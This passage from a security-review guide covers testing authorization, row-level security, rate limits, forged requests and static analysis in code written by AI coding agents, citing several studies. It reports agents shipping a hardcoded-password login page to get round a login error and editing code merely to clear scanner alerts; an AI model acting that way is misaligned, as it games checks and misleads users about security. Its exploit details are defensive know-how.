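`browsers` holds a simulated browser for each caller, `new_order` is a fresh order belonging to the owner, and `payments` lists the payments made by the stand-in for the provider. Without the ownership check, the test passes for the anonymous visitor and the owner but fails for the other two callers.

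Each caller needs a fresh order. If the callers shared one and Ana's request went first, Ben would get a 409, "already refunded", and a tester who counts any error as a refusal would miss the gap. Ana's own request shows that the request works. If its address were misspelled, every caller would get an error and all the refusals would look correct. The test also counts payments, since a program could pay before refusing the request.

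### Why every caller needs a column

Testers often try only a second customer. Two faults from Tenzai's experiment with five coding agents would have escaped such a test. The details come from a blog post about the experiment, xhack-net's *Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin*. In a shop built by Codex, the program checked who owned an order only if the user had the role "shopper", so users with any other role could read everyone's orders. In code by Claude Code, the function for deleting a product checked ownership only for logged-in users. In Python, the second fault would look like this:

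```python
if current_user.is_authenticated and product.seller_id != current_user.id:
    abort(403)
db.delete_product(product)
```

Another seller gets a 403. For an anonymous visitor, the first half of the condition is false, so the program skips the refusal and deletes the product.

### When the browser queries the database directly

Some applications have almost no server code of their own. The browser queries a hosted database such as Supabase, using a key that anyone can read in the page. The key is meant to be public. Row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which rows each user may read or change, protects the data. If it is off for a table, anyone with the key may be able to read the whole table.

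Many sites built with Lovable, a service that creates applications from chat prompts, had this gap. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes finding it on Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. In March 2025, Palmer, who works for Lovable's competitor Replit, inspected the browser's requests, changed one to retrieve every row, and received the email addresses of about 500 users.

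Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 Lovable projects and made the same change to the requests it found. In 170 projects (10.3%), at least one request exposed data. Across these sites, the data included phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. The script did not log in, so it could not find data that only logged-in users could reach.

Two months later, Linkable's database applied rules to requests from logged-in users. But when Palmer removed the part of the request that identified the user, the database again allowed reading and writing. Palmer added a record with the payment status "paid", which bypassed the site's payment step. Testing the anonymous column would have revealed this unauthorized access.

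The CVE record, as reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. It also records that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Palmer suspects that many customers did not understand the rules they were supposed to set. Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a table had any rule. The rule `USING (true)`, which lets everyone read every row, would pass.

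If the refund shop worked this way, it could protect its table of refunds like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE refunds ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "Buyers can view their own refunds"
ON refunds FOR SELECT
TO authenticated
USING ( (SELECT auth.uid()) = buyer_id );
```

Once row-level security is on, the database blocks anything that no rule allows. Buyers can read their own refunds, but nobody can change a refund from the browser. Support staff would need a separate rule or a page on the shop's server. Because a rule covers whole rows, *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) recommends keeping sensitive and public columns in separate tables.

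Palmer also advises project owners to try requests that the application should refuse, both without logging in and as one user asking for another's data. A protected table can return an empty list instead of an error. An unprotected table also returns an empty list if it has no rows, so the tester should first add rows that belong to someone else.

Read access and write access need separate tests. On January 31, 2026, the cloud security company Wiz alerted Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said that AI had written all the code, to a similar gap. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the public key gave access to 1.5 million login tokens and to private messages. Moltbook blocked access to the sensitive tables in two rounds of fixes, but Wiz changed a post and found that anyone could still edit any post. After a third fix, Wiz found more exposed tables, one of which held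 29,631 email addresses. Moltbook secured the last of these tables about three hours after the first report.

### Controls that no single function shows

The refund program can match its authorization table in all 12 cells and still lack controls that should cover the whole application. The reviewer looks for each of these controls in the program's setup code, the framework's settings and any gateway in front of the program, then tests the control from outside.

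The shop's rule allows five refund requests per customer per hour, so the tester sends six and expects the last to get a 429, the code for too many requests. The tester then checks how the program counts requests. If it counts by network address, it may take that address from `X-Forwarded-For`, a header that gateways use to pass on where a request came from. A program that accepts this header from anyone lets an attacker pose as a new visitor with each request. Only one of the 15 applications in Tenzai's experiment limited login attempts, and according to xhack-net, Tenzai's attack agent got around the limit by faking this header. The refund limit should count requests by customer account. If the shop runs four copies of its server, the copies must also share one count, or a customer could make up to 20 requests an hour.

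Protection against forged requests needs its own test because a forged request comes from the browser of someone with permission. Suppose Ben has a refund on hold and sends support a link to his own website. The page contains a hidden form that submits itself to the shop's approval address. When an employee opens the page, their browser may attach the shop's login cookie, and `approve_refund` then treats the request as coming from a member of support. Some browsers withhold the cookie in this situation by default, but the shop should not depend on that.

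The usual defence is a random token that the shop puts in its own pages, where Ben's website cannot read it, and requires with every change. Flask does not include this protection, so the developer has to add an extension or write it. To test it, the reviewer sends the approval request with a valid support login but no token, and the shop should refuse it. The reviewer should run this test with the live settings, because developers often turn the protection off in automated tests to let simulated browsers submit forms. The refund request is harder to forge because it needs JSON data, which an ordinary form on another website cannot send.

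Security headers are instructions in the server's replies that restrict what a browser will do with a page. `Content-Security-Policy` limits which scripts may run, `X-Frame-Options` stops other websites from showing the page inside their own, and `Strict-Transport-Security` makes the browser use encrypted connections. The reviewer can see them with `curl -I` or in the browser's developer tools, and should check an error page as well as a normal one. If a header is missing, another mistake can do more damage, but the missing header is seldom a vulnerability by itself.

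The last gap is easy to miss, because the code for the control exists. Middleware is code that a framework runs on requests before they reach the function for their address. It does nothing until the developer attaches it:

```python
def limit_refunds():
    if request.endpoint == "refund" and over_limit(current_user):
        abort(429)

# never written: app.before_request(limit_refunds)
```

In DryRun's experiment, every codebase defined middleware for rate limiting, but no agent connected it to the application. A reviewer who searches such a project for "limit" will find the function and may assume that the control works. The reviewer should therefore search for where the code uses the function. If its name appears only in its definition, the control is not running.

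Middleware can also cover only part of an application. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, describe a coding agent that wrote a check for access keys but attached it only to a new group of addresses, leaving eleven older functions open. It is safer to attach such a check to the whole application and list the public pages as exceptions, because if a public page is left off the list, visitors can't open it and somebody complains.

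### What agents built from neutral prompts

Tenzai's experiment is the clearest evidence that coding agents leave these controls out when nobody asks for them. In December 2025, Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin each built a shop, a forum and a file server from identical prompts that specified the features and technology but gave no security guidance. Tenzai searched the 15 applications for vulnerabilities with static analysers (CodeQL, Semgrep and Snyk) and two attack agents, its own and Claude Code. People verified every finding.

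SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* gives a total of 69 vulnerabilities, while the researchers' summary of their talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) gives 70. In the earlier count of 69, Codex, Cursor and Replit had 13 each, Devin had 14 and Claude Code had 16. With only three applications per agent, these differences are too small to rank the agents. Ori David of Tenzai similarly said "we don't really have a winner", as Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*.

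None of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting vulnerability. The agents consistently passed users' text to the database separately from the query. They often did not sanitize input to prevent cross-site scripting, but the frameworks they used made the input harmless when displaying it.

Authorization has no such ready-made solution. The agents handled simple cases well but made mistakes when the rules became complex, even though the prompts described in detail who was allowed to do what. A complete specification is therefore not enough, and the reviewer still has to test each cell of the table.

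The agents almost never attempted the application-wide controls. None of the 15 applications had working protection against forged requests, though two contained failed attempts, and none set security headers. In Ong and Vikati's smaller test, Claude Code and Codex also added no rate limiting or security headers in any of the 12 sessions. Ong and Vikati note on their site, Amplifying, that in production a rate limit often runs in a gateway. These counts cover only what the agents wrote, so a company with a well-configured gateway may be safer than they suggest.

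Tenzai sells an attack agent like the one it used, so it benefits from a high count. Human verification makes false findings less likely. However, Tenzai did not test applications that people had written from the same prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether human programmers would have done better.

The researchers then tried three remedies with the same prompts: adding general security instructions, having an agent insert specific security requirements before the work began, and having the coding agent review its own finished code. In the conference summary, they say these solve "a lot (but not all)" of the problems, but they don't give figures or rank the three. Tenzai was more pessimistic in its January post. According to xhack-net, the post cited research in which similar prompts brought no meaningful improvement. The difference may be that a reminder works better for a standard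 control missing from a new application than for a rule hidden in an existing project, but Tenzai's summary lacks the detail needed to test that explanation.

### Authorization in larger applications

Small test applications may make agents look better at authorization than they are. Some of the evidence comes from *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (July 2026), for which the makers of Xint, an automated security testing product, used it to scan 28 applications. Twenty-seven were small, new message boards or link shorteners written by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The other was Gnuboard7, a large message-board system that AI had rewritten from an older version to make it more secure.

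| Type of flaw | 27 small applications | Gnuboard7 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource exhaustion | 71 | 22 | 93 |
| Authorization, including IDOR | 22 | 66 | 88 |
| Injection | 3 | 41 | 44 |
| All others | 100 | 109 | 209 |
| All flaws | 196 | 238 | 434 |

Resource exhaustion, the most common type, includes missing rate limits and pages that return an unlimited number of records. An attacker can use such gaps to slow or stop a server. Xint warns that its scores overstate the severity of many of these gaps, because an attacker often has to fill the application with data first.

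Authorization flaws, mostly IDOR, made up 11% of the findings in the small applications and 28% in Gnuboard7. Xint had expected more of them. In the small applications, the models consistently added simple ownership checks, such as one that stopped a user from editing another user's post. The checks failed when permission depended on both the user and the object. For example, someone who managed one message board could also edit a board they did not manage.

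Authorization's share of the findings rises from 11% in the small applications to 28% in Gnuboard7, partly because resource exhaustion falls from 36% to 9%, which leaves a larger share for everything else. With resource exhaustion excluded, authorization still rises from 18% to 31%. But Gnuboard7 is a single application, and besides being larger than the others, it is a rewrite of a mature product and has many more features and types of user.

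Xint's report is also inconsistent about how certain the flaws are. It describes all 434 as proven exploitable in its account of the method, but according to its caveats, they were checked against the code and not tested with live attacks. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* repeats the stronger claim. The company behind Xint sells the scanner and recommends it in the report as the answer to the problem.

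Deng and colleagues studied applications that people had built for their own purposes. They collected 9,041 open-source projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and randomly sampled 200 of the publicly available web applications among them. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, using different instructions. The researchers merged duplicate reports and had another agent try to confirm each finding, then two of them checked the findings that remained by hand. This reduced 11,150 raw reports to 1,186 vulnerabilities. One of the three researchers works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot.

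Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability, and 128 (64%) had broken access control, the most common category. More than three-quarters of the access-control flaws were in server code. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information. The largest applications averaged 12.4 vulnerabilities of all kinds, compared with 2.1 in the smallest, but the largest had about a quarter as many per line of code.

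Injection came second and affected 54% of the applications, which seems to contradict Tenzai's result. Xint also reports that injection "barely showed up", which is true of its small applications. In Gnuboard7, however, injection made up 17% of the findings, the same share as in the 200 real applications. Tenzai's applications were small too, and its prompts specified the technology. Agents avoided injection in these small applications, but that doesn't justify skipping the check for it in a larger one.

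Deng and colleagues also classified how each vulnerability arose, based on the code and its history. In 55% of cases, the code broke a rule that the user's request had not mentioned. A list of entry points would expose several of the others. In one application, an agent had worked around a login error by adding a second login page with a fixed password in the code. In another, password checking was only a to-do comment, and the live site let in anyone who entered a registered email address. When an agent repeated 70 of the tasks, it reintroduced the vulnerability in 26% of runs with a short prompt and in 11% when told to write code "ready for production".

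Another 9% of the vulnerabilities arose when an agent applied a protection in one place and not in others, as with the 11 unguarded functions. A review of only the latest change would miss these, because the gap is in code the change didn't touch. Such gaps can last through the whole of development. In DryRun's racing game, Claude Code's first change let anyone perform a destructive operation without logging in, and the finished game still allowed it. DryRun's own reviewer found problems in 26 of the 30 changes it examined, though Help Net Security mentions no human check of those findings.

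The shop can guard against this by running the authorization tests after every change, along with one that fails if a function is missing from the table:

```python
def test_every_function_has_a_row():
    served = {rule.endpoint for rule in app.url_map.iter_rules()}
    assert served <= set(EXPECTED_ANSWERS)
```

`EXPECTED_ANSWERS` is the authorization table, keyed by function name. If an agent adds a second login page, the test fails until someone decides who may use it. The test covers only Flask routes, so the reviewer still has to check WebSockets and direct database access separately.

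## What static analysis and formal verification can detect

Tests like this one run the program, whereas a static analyser, or scanner, only reads the code, so it can cover a whole project in minutes. Most scanner rules match dangerous code, such as `eval(request.data)`, which runs any text a visitor sends. Such rules can't detect the refund program's missing ownership check because there is no code to match. They also can't distinguish a function that lacks a necessary check from one that needs no check, such as a function that displays product reviews.

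A tool can report missing code only if it has a basis for determining that the code should be there. That basis can be the language's syntax, a list of dangerous operations, patterns in the rest of the project, or a rule that a person has written.

### Empty handlers and ignored results

An empty exception handler is the easiest omission to detect, because the handler itself is visible. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, turns the code into a tree of its grammatical parts and examines each handler. Its rule B110 matches this code:

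```python
try:
    db.add_ledger_row(order.id, amount)
except Exception:
    pass
```

The rule's documentation, OpenStack's *B110*, says that a program should at least log such errors, since a burst of them can indicate an attack. Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)* describes the same rule in Ruff, another Python checker, and suggests replacing `pass` with a log message. Logging the error silences the warning, but here the payment would still have no ledger row. Bandit rates the finding as low severity, according to OpenStack, so a scan limited to medium severity and above leaves it out.

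The Python guidance from OpenSSF (the Open Source Security Foundation) lists related rules in Ruff, Pylint and flake8 that report a bare `except:`, which names no exception type. None of them matches the handler in the fraud check, which names `TimeoutError` and returns `True`.

Rules for ignored return values need more configuration, because ignoring a result is often harmless. JetBrains' *Result of method call ignored* covers simple getters, methods listed in its settings, and methods that programmers have annotated. It would miss an ignored result from a shop's own `redeem` method until someone listed or annotated it. Trail of Bits' *Finding unhandled errors using CodeQL* (2022) describes a broader approach for projects that report failures through their own error type. CodeQL stores a program in a database that reviewers can query. The query starts from every call that returns the error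 type, so one custom rule covers all the project's functions that return it.

### Compilers that reject unhandled errors

Some languages make error handling part of compilation. In Java, a method can declare a checked exception, and code that calls the method must either catch the exception or declare it too:

```java
void addLedgerRow(Order order, int amount) throws LedgerException { ... }

void refund(Order order, int amount) {
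    provider.pay(order.buyerAccount, amount);
    addLedgerRow(order, amount);   // does not compile: unreported exception
}
```

Rust combines a function's result and its possible error in a single value, so the caller has to deal with the error before using the result.

These compilers ensure that the code addresses the error, but not that it does so correctly. Adding an empty catch block, `catch (LedgerException e) {}`, makes the Java code compile. The customer would then see a message that the refund succeeded while the ledger had no row for it, which is harder to notice than a 500 error. A coding agent that edits its code until it compiles could easily stop at the empty catch block.

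### Following a value to a dangerous operation

Data-flow analysis looks for a path from an outside value to a dangerous operation with no check on the way. This code sends a customer an invoice:

```python
name = request.args["invoice"]               # the visitor chooses this
path = os.path.join("/srv/invoices", name)
return send_file(path)                       # sends whatever file is there
```

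The analyser has a list of sources, such as `request.args`, and a list of sinks, such as `send_file`. It marks `name` as untrusted, carries the mark to `path`, and reports that an untrusted value reaches the sink. A third list contains functions that make a value safe. If the code passed `name` through `secure_filename`, which removes `../`, the analyser would drop the mark and report nothing. CodeQL can follow values this way across functions.

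The results depend on the lists, and no standard list includes the shop's `provider.pay`, so the analyser gives no warning when the refund amount reaches it. Some analysers also treat converting a value to an integer as making it safe. The conversion prevents SQL injection, but it doesn't stop a refund of 10,000, which is already an integer.

### Inferring a rule from the rest of the project

If 19 of 20 functions that load an order compare its buyer with the current user, the twentieth probably should too. Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, turned this idea into a way of finding errors without knowing a project's rules in advance. Their tool starts from templates such as "security check Y protects operation X", tries every pair of functions that could fill the template, and counts how often the code follows the supposed rule. It then ranks the exceptions with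 this score:

z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

Here *n* is the number of places where the rule could apply, *e* is the number that follow it, and 0.9 is the researchers' usual baseline share. The score is 0.75 when 19 of 20 functions follow the rule and 10.4 when 999 of 1,000 do, so the exception in the second case ranks much higher on the list. Reviewers read from the top and stop when false alarms become too common.

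The researchers used this method to search the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD for calls whose results the code should have checked for failure. They found 195 bugs and 37 false alarms. In 116 of the bugs, the function that could fail was one they had not previously known about. A related check compared Linux functions that do the same job for different devices. Of those that receive data from a user's program, 55 treated the data's address as unsafe, and two used it directly, and both uses were security errors.

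A checker can detect a contradiction within one function without counting how often a pattern appears elsewhere. If code reads `order.buyer_id` and only afterwards tests whether `order` is null, the test is either unnecessary or too late. Engler and colleagues found 102 bugs of this kind in Linux, with four false alarms.

Tools still use this method. PVS-Studio's *V1071. Return value is not always used* (2021) describes a warning for C and C++ that appears when fewer than 10% of calls to a function ignore its result. The warning is meant for functions without the `nodiscard` attribute, which marks results that callers should use.

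Inference works badly in small programs and in programs that consistently omit a check. Three functions in the refund shop load an order, and only `show_refund` checks the buyer. The score for one of three is −3.3, so the tool would not infer the rule. If a model leaves the same check out of every function, the program contains no inconsistency for the tool to detect.

### Searching for an input that breaks a rule

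A solver such as Z3 takes a set of conditions and searches for values that satisfy all of them. To check a program, a person or a tool translates part of the code into conditions and adds one that describes a violation. For refunds, the rule is that the amount must be between 1 and the price paid:

```python
from z3 import Ints, Or, Solver

amount, paid = Ints("amount paid")
s = Solver()
s.add(paid >= 0)
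s.add(Or(amount < 1, amount > paid))     # a refund that breaks the rule
print(s.check())                         # sat
```

The answer `sat`, for "satisfiable", means that such a refund exists, and the solver can give an example, such as 101 on an order of 100. If a developer adds only the upper bound, `s.add(amount <= paid)`, the answer is still `sat`, because 0 and −40 remain possible. Adding the lower bound as well changes the answer to `unsat`, which means that no whole-number refund, whatever the order's price, can pass the guard and break the rule. No number of tests could show this for every amount and price.

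The proof covers only what the conditions describe. These conditions leave out the conversion by `int()`, so the proof doesn't cover a request for 100.01. Someone also has to supply the rule, because the solver can't derive it from the code.

Tools can check some rules without human input because those rules are the same for every program. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) applied several of them to generated code. They wrote 500 prompts for ordinary programming tasks, 100 in each of five categories, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their tool, COBALT, searched the 3,500 resulting programs for risky patterns, then, where possible, used the Z3 solver to look for an input that triggers a fault.

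COBALT reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Z3 produced a violating input for 1,055 findings, and the others are based only on a pattern match. Integer arithmetic had the highest rate (87%), followed by memory allocation (67%), input handling (56%), authentication (44%) and cryptography (25%).

All seven models often wrote this line of C, which reserves memory for `n` integers of 4 bytes each:

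```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Z3 found the input n = 1,073,741,825. Multiplied by 4, that is 4,294,967,300, but a 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, so the count starts again from zero and the result is 4. The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for one integer, and then writes more than a billion integers into and beyond that space. The missing guard goes before the allocation:

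```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;
```

Blain and Noiseux compared COBALT with six conventional tools on an earlier set of 250 programs, which five models had generated from 50 prompts. COBALT flagged 162 of the programs and produced a violating input for 90 of those.

| Tool | Programs scanned | Programs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | 250 | 16 |
| Bandit | 163 in Python | 5 |
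| Cppcheck | 87 in C | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 87 in C | 0 |
| FlawFinder | 87 in C | 4 |
| CodeQL | 90 with a violating input | 0 |

Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 7.6% of the programs, though the paper's summary gives this figure for all six tools. The six tools missed 88 (97.8%) of the 90 programs with a violating input. They flagged the other two for using `strcat`, a risky function for joining text, not for the overflow.

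The comparison measures how many of COBALT's findings the other tools share, so it can't show what COBALT misses. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind COBALT. They attribute the other tools' misses to overflow in allocation arithmetic, but 22 of the 90 programs are in Python, which has no `malloc` and whose integers don't wrap around.

A violating input is also weaker evidence than the paper's term "formally proven exploitable" suggests. COBALT lets `n` be any 32-bit number, but if the function's only caller limits `n` to 1,000, nobody can send the violating value. On an ordinary 64-bit system, C does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, so the same `n` requests about 4.3 gigabytes and nothing wraps. Blain and Noiseux built test programs for seven selected findings and confirmed six, including two writes outside reserved memory and an SQL injection. These tests show that the faults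 can be real, but not how many of the 1,055 an attacker could reach in use.

Blain and Noiseux ran two more trials on the earlier set. In the first, they told the models to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs in 250, and hardly changed for memory allocation. In the second, they gave each model its own programs with a violating input and asked it to review them for vulnerabilities. The models identified 70 of 89 (78.7%). Blain and Noiseux conclude that models have knowledge that they fail to apply when writing code. But the trial included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

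The five categories also don't cover most of the omissions in the refund program. For instance, the authentication prompts concern password storage, login tokens and sessions, not checking whether a user owns a record.

### How much ordinary scanners miss

Studies that judge security independently of any scanner give a fairer measure of how much scanners detect. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs written by three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two from the older Qwen2.5 family. On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with its own security tests, 62% to 87% of the working programs were insecure, depending on the model. The scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these. The researchers had turned off Bandit's low-severity alerts, including the rule for empty handlers, but many of the benchmark's weaknesses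 have no pattern for a scanner to match.

Scanner results depend heavily on the tasks. On RiskyPy, whose tasks were chosen to trigger scanner alerts, the scanners flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs but also most of the secure ones, so an alert did little to distinguish the two.

Removing the alerts did not reliably make the code safer either. When Lunghi and colleagues used scanner reports to guide the models on RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. The share that a separate AI judge rated both working and secure rose significantly in only two. A clean scan is therefore especially weak evidence of security when the agent has edited its code to clear the same scanner's alerts.

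A static analyzer can estimate the share of secure programs almost correctly while misjudging many individual programs. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had people label 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, each for the one weakness that its task was designed to provoke. The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, and Semgrep judged 60% secure. The totals were close because Semgrep's false alarms offset the vulnerable programs it missed; it found only 54% of them. CodeQL found 34%. When both tools flagged a program, they were right 76% of the time, but they both flagged only 30% of the vulnerable programs.

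### Scanning and attacking the same programs

*Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku, shows which faults static analysis, automated testing of running programs, and manual review each find. Khan had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write five server programs for each of five tasks: login, user roles, file uploads, payments, and webhooks, which are automatic messages between services. The prompts described only features. Khan scanned all 75 programs with the static analyzers Bandit and Semgrep, then ran them and tested them with Schemathesis, which reads a description of a program's interface and generates thousands of valid and invalid requests. Khan then read and attacked 30 of the programs by hand.

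| Method | Programs | Findings | Typical findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static scan | 75 | 107 | Passwords and keys in the code, open network settings |
| Dynamic scan | 75 | 161 | Crashes on unusual input, replies that reveal who has an account |
| Manual review and attack | 30 | 45 | Missing ownership checks, users who can make themselves administrators |

The static scanners raised alerts in 61 of the 75 programs, but 34% of the alerts were false. The 107 confirmed findings included 13 cases of poor exception handling, some of them empty handlers written by GPT-5.2.

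Seventy of the dynamic scanner's findings were requests that ended in error 500. Payment programs were the most prone to these errors. One written by DeepSeek accepted an order total too large for its database and did not handle the resulting exception. Khan rates these errors as high severity because an attacker could trigger them repeatedly to take the service down. Many are probably only bugs, because these programs use FastAPI, which normally keeps serving other users after an error, as Flask does.

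The dynamic scanner found no way around access control, but it had little chance to. In the user-roles task, only an administrator could create accounts, so the scanner never logged in. Khan's manual attacks then exposed missing ownership checks in programs that the scanners had cleared. (The thesis's recommendations credit the dynamic scan with catching these, which contradicts its own results.)

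Both scans also missed some of the other flaws found by manual review. GPT-5.2 wrote a registration page that accepted a `role` field, so anyone could sign up as an administrator. The request was valid under the program's own description, and neither scanner had information that customers should not choose their role. GPT-5.2 also wrote a payment program that checked whether an order was already paid but did not lock the order, so simultaneous requests charged the customer more than once.

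Khan found flaws in 22 of the 30 programs (73%), but this is not an estimate for all 75 programs, because Khan had picked the three with the best scan results and the three with the worst from each task. The ranking of the models is also uncertain. DeepSeek had the most findings with every method and Gemini the fewest, but DeepSeek's programs had nearly twice as many web addresses to attack. The dynamic scan produced slightly more findings per address for Gemini's programs.

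### What a scanner can report in the refund program

None of the standard rules described above reports any of the refund program's five omissions. Bandit's B110 comes closest. It would report the fraud check's handler if it were `except Exception: pass`, but that version would be safe, because the function would return `None`, which Python treats as false, and the program would refuse the refund. B110 does not report the version that fails open.

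Custom rules can do better. This Semgrep rule reports any function that loads an order and never compares its buyer with the current user:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: order-without-owner-check
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Loads an order but never compares its buyer with the user
    patterns:
      - pattern: |
          def $F(...):
              ...
              $ORDER = db.get_order_or_404(...)
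              ...
      - pattern-not: |
          def $F(...):
              ...
              if <... $ORDER.buyer_id != current_user.id ...>:
                  ...
              ...
```

`$F` and `$ORDER` stand for any names, and `...` for any code. In the shop, the rule correctly reports `refund` and ignores `show_refund`. It also reports `approve_refund`, which is a false alarm because support staff are allowed to approve refunds on other people's orders. The shop would have to list that function as an exception.

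| Omission | What a custom rule could report | What its author must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ownership not checked | Functions that load an order without comparing the buyer | Who may act on an order |
| 2. Amount without bounds | Amounts that reach `provider.pay` without a comparison with the price paid | The smallest and largest refund allowed |
| 3. Timeout counts as "allowed" | Handlers that return `True` in a security check | Which functions are security checks |
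| 4. Paid refund goes unrecorded | Calls to `provider.pay` without an idempotency key | How the provider treats repeated payments |
| 5. No limit on requests | Functions that move money and have no rate limit attached | The limit, and whether a gateway applies it |

A person can write the rules for omissions 3 and 4 with only technical knowledge of the project. The other three rules depend on the shop's decisions, so the reviewer should write them from the list of required checks. Each rule can then run on every change and report the next function where an agent leaves out the same check.

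A custom rule confirms that a check is present, not that it works. The ownership rule would accept a condition that skips the comparison for anonymous visitors. The rule for omission 4 would accept a program that creates a new idempotency key for every request. To find that fault, the reviewer has to make the ledger write fail and send the request again.

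## Testing how the code behaves when something fails

Coding agents often deliver code without tests, and the tests they do write seldom check how the code handles failures. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, from July 2026, examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents in open-source Java and Python projects. Of the pull requests that changed program code, 50.4% changed no tests.

For merged requests they could build, the researchers ran each project's tests with and without the agent's own and recorded which added lines ran. Without the agents' tests, 61.5% of the added lines ran in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In requests that included tests, the agents' tests raised average coverage by 15.6 percentage points in Java and 9.6 in Python, but coverage rose in only 36% of those Java requests and 22% of the Python ones. Most of the Python requests with no increase did add new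 tests, but those tests ran other code.

Tests missed 81.0% of the added try-catch lines in Python and 86.0% in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. In Python, tests also missed 74% of method calls and 63% of assignments, so error handling was missed only somewhat more often than the rest of the code. The study includes no human-written requests for comparison.

### What running a handler shows

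Coverage tools record that a line ran, which does not show that it behaved safely. In this test, a stand-in makes the fraud service time out:

```python
def test_slow_fraud_service(buyer, order_of_100, slow_fraud_service):
    reply = buyer.post(f"/orders/{order_of_100.id}/refund",
                       json={"amount": 40})
    assert reply.status_code == 200
```

The handler runs, so the coverage tool marks `return True` as covered. The test passes because the refund goes ahead, even though the refund is the error. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes the same gap in coding benchmarks, where faulty code can follow the same path as correct code and the assertions don't detect the wrong result.

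Coverage is an especially poor guide when the code may already be wrong, as is usually the case when reviewing an agent's work. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), 11 models wrote over 100,000 tests for Java methods with known bugs. Coverage gave some indication of which model's tests would catch later bugs when the models received the corrected code, but it did not reliably indicate whether the tests would expose the existing bug when they received the buggy code.

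Even so, running an error handler once can reveal a lot, as an older study of human-written software found. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) analysed 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they cut off all or most users or lost their data. In 92% of these, the software had signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly.

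Simple tests of the error handlers could have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, the mistake was trivial: the handler was empty or only wrote to the log, it caught too broad an exception and shut down the whole system, or it contained a "TODO" comment. One handler with such a comment brought down a 4,000-machine cluster. In the other 23%, any test that ran the faulty lines would have revealed the problem. The researchers also wrote a scanner for the trivial mistakes and found five empty handlers in the scanner's own code.

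These figures are evidence that programmers left serious faults in error handlers that nobody had run. They cannot be used to compare how much people and agents test error handling, because they describe failures rather than handlers. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each handler and working backwards to a test that triggers it. Random faults seldom produce the sequence of events that a particular handler needs, and Hadoop, the project behind two of the five systems, had these failures despite having its own tool for injecting errors.

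### Invalid and boundary inputs

The cheapest tests send values that the program should reject. They are worth writing for every operation with known limits, and the list of required checks supplies those limits. For the refund amount on an order of 100, one test can cover seven bad values:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("amount",
                         [None, "", -40, 0, True, 100.01, 101])
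def test_rejects_bad_amount(amount, buyer, order_of_100, payments):
    reply = buyer.post(f"/orders/{order_of_100.id}/refund",
                       json={"amount": amount})
    assert payments == []
    assert reply.status_code == 400
```

The original program fails all seven. If the test checks the payments before the status code, the test report shows which values led to a payment and which only caused an unhandled exception. A second test should confirm that the program accepts 1 and 100, because a function that refused every refund would pass the first test. Requests made under another user's identity belong in the authorization tests.

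### Making each outside call fail

To test what happens when the database goes down, the tester uses fault injection, which means making a dependency fail on purpose. Changing the customer's input can't test this. Fault injection takes more work than input tests, so it is most useful where a program does something it cannot undo or has to keep two systems in agreement, and the refund program does both.

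1. List the calls that leave the program.
2. Replace one call with a stand-in that raises an exception, times out or returns a malformed reply.
3. Send the request.
4. Restore the call and send the request again.
5. Check the money and the records, then the replies.

This test makes the ledger write fail:

```python
def broken(*args, **kwargs):
    raise ConnectionError

def test_ledger_write_fails(buyer, order_of_100, payments, monkeypatch):
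    url = f"/orders/{order_of_100.id}/refund"
    with monkeypatch.context() as m:
        m.setattr(db, "add_ledger_row", broken)
        buyer.post(url, json={"amount": 100})
    buyer.post(url, json={"amount": 100})      # the database works again
    assert sum(payments) == 100
```

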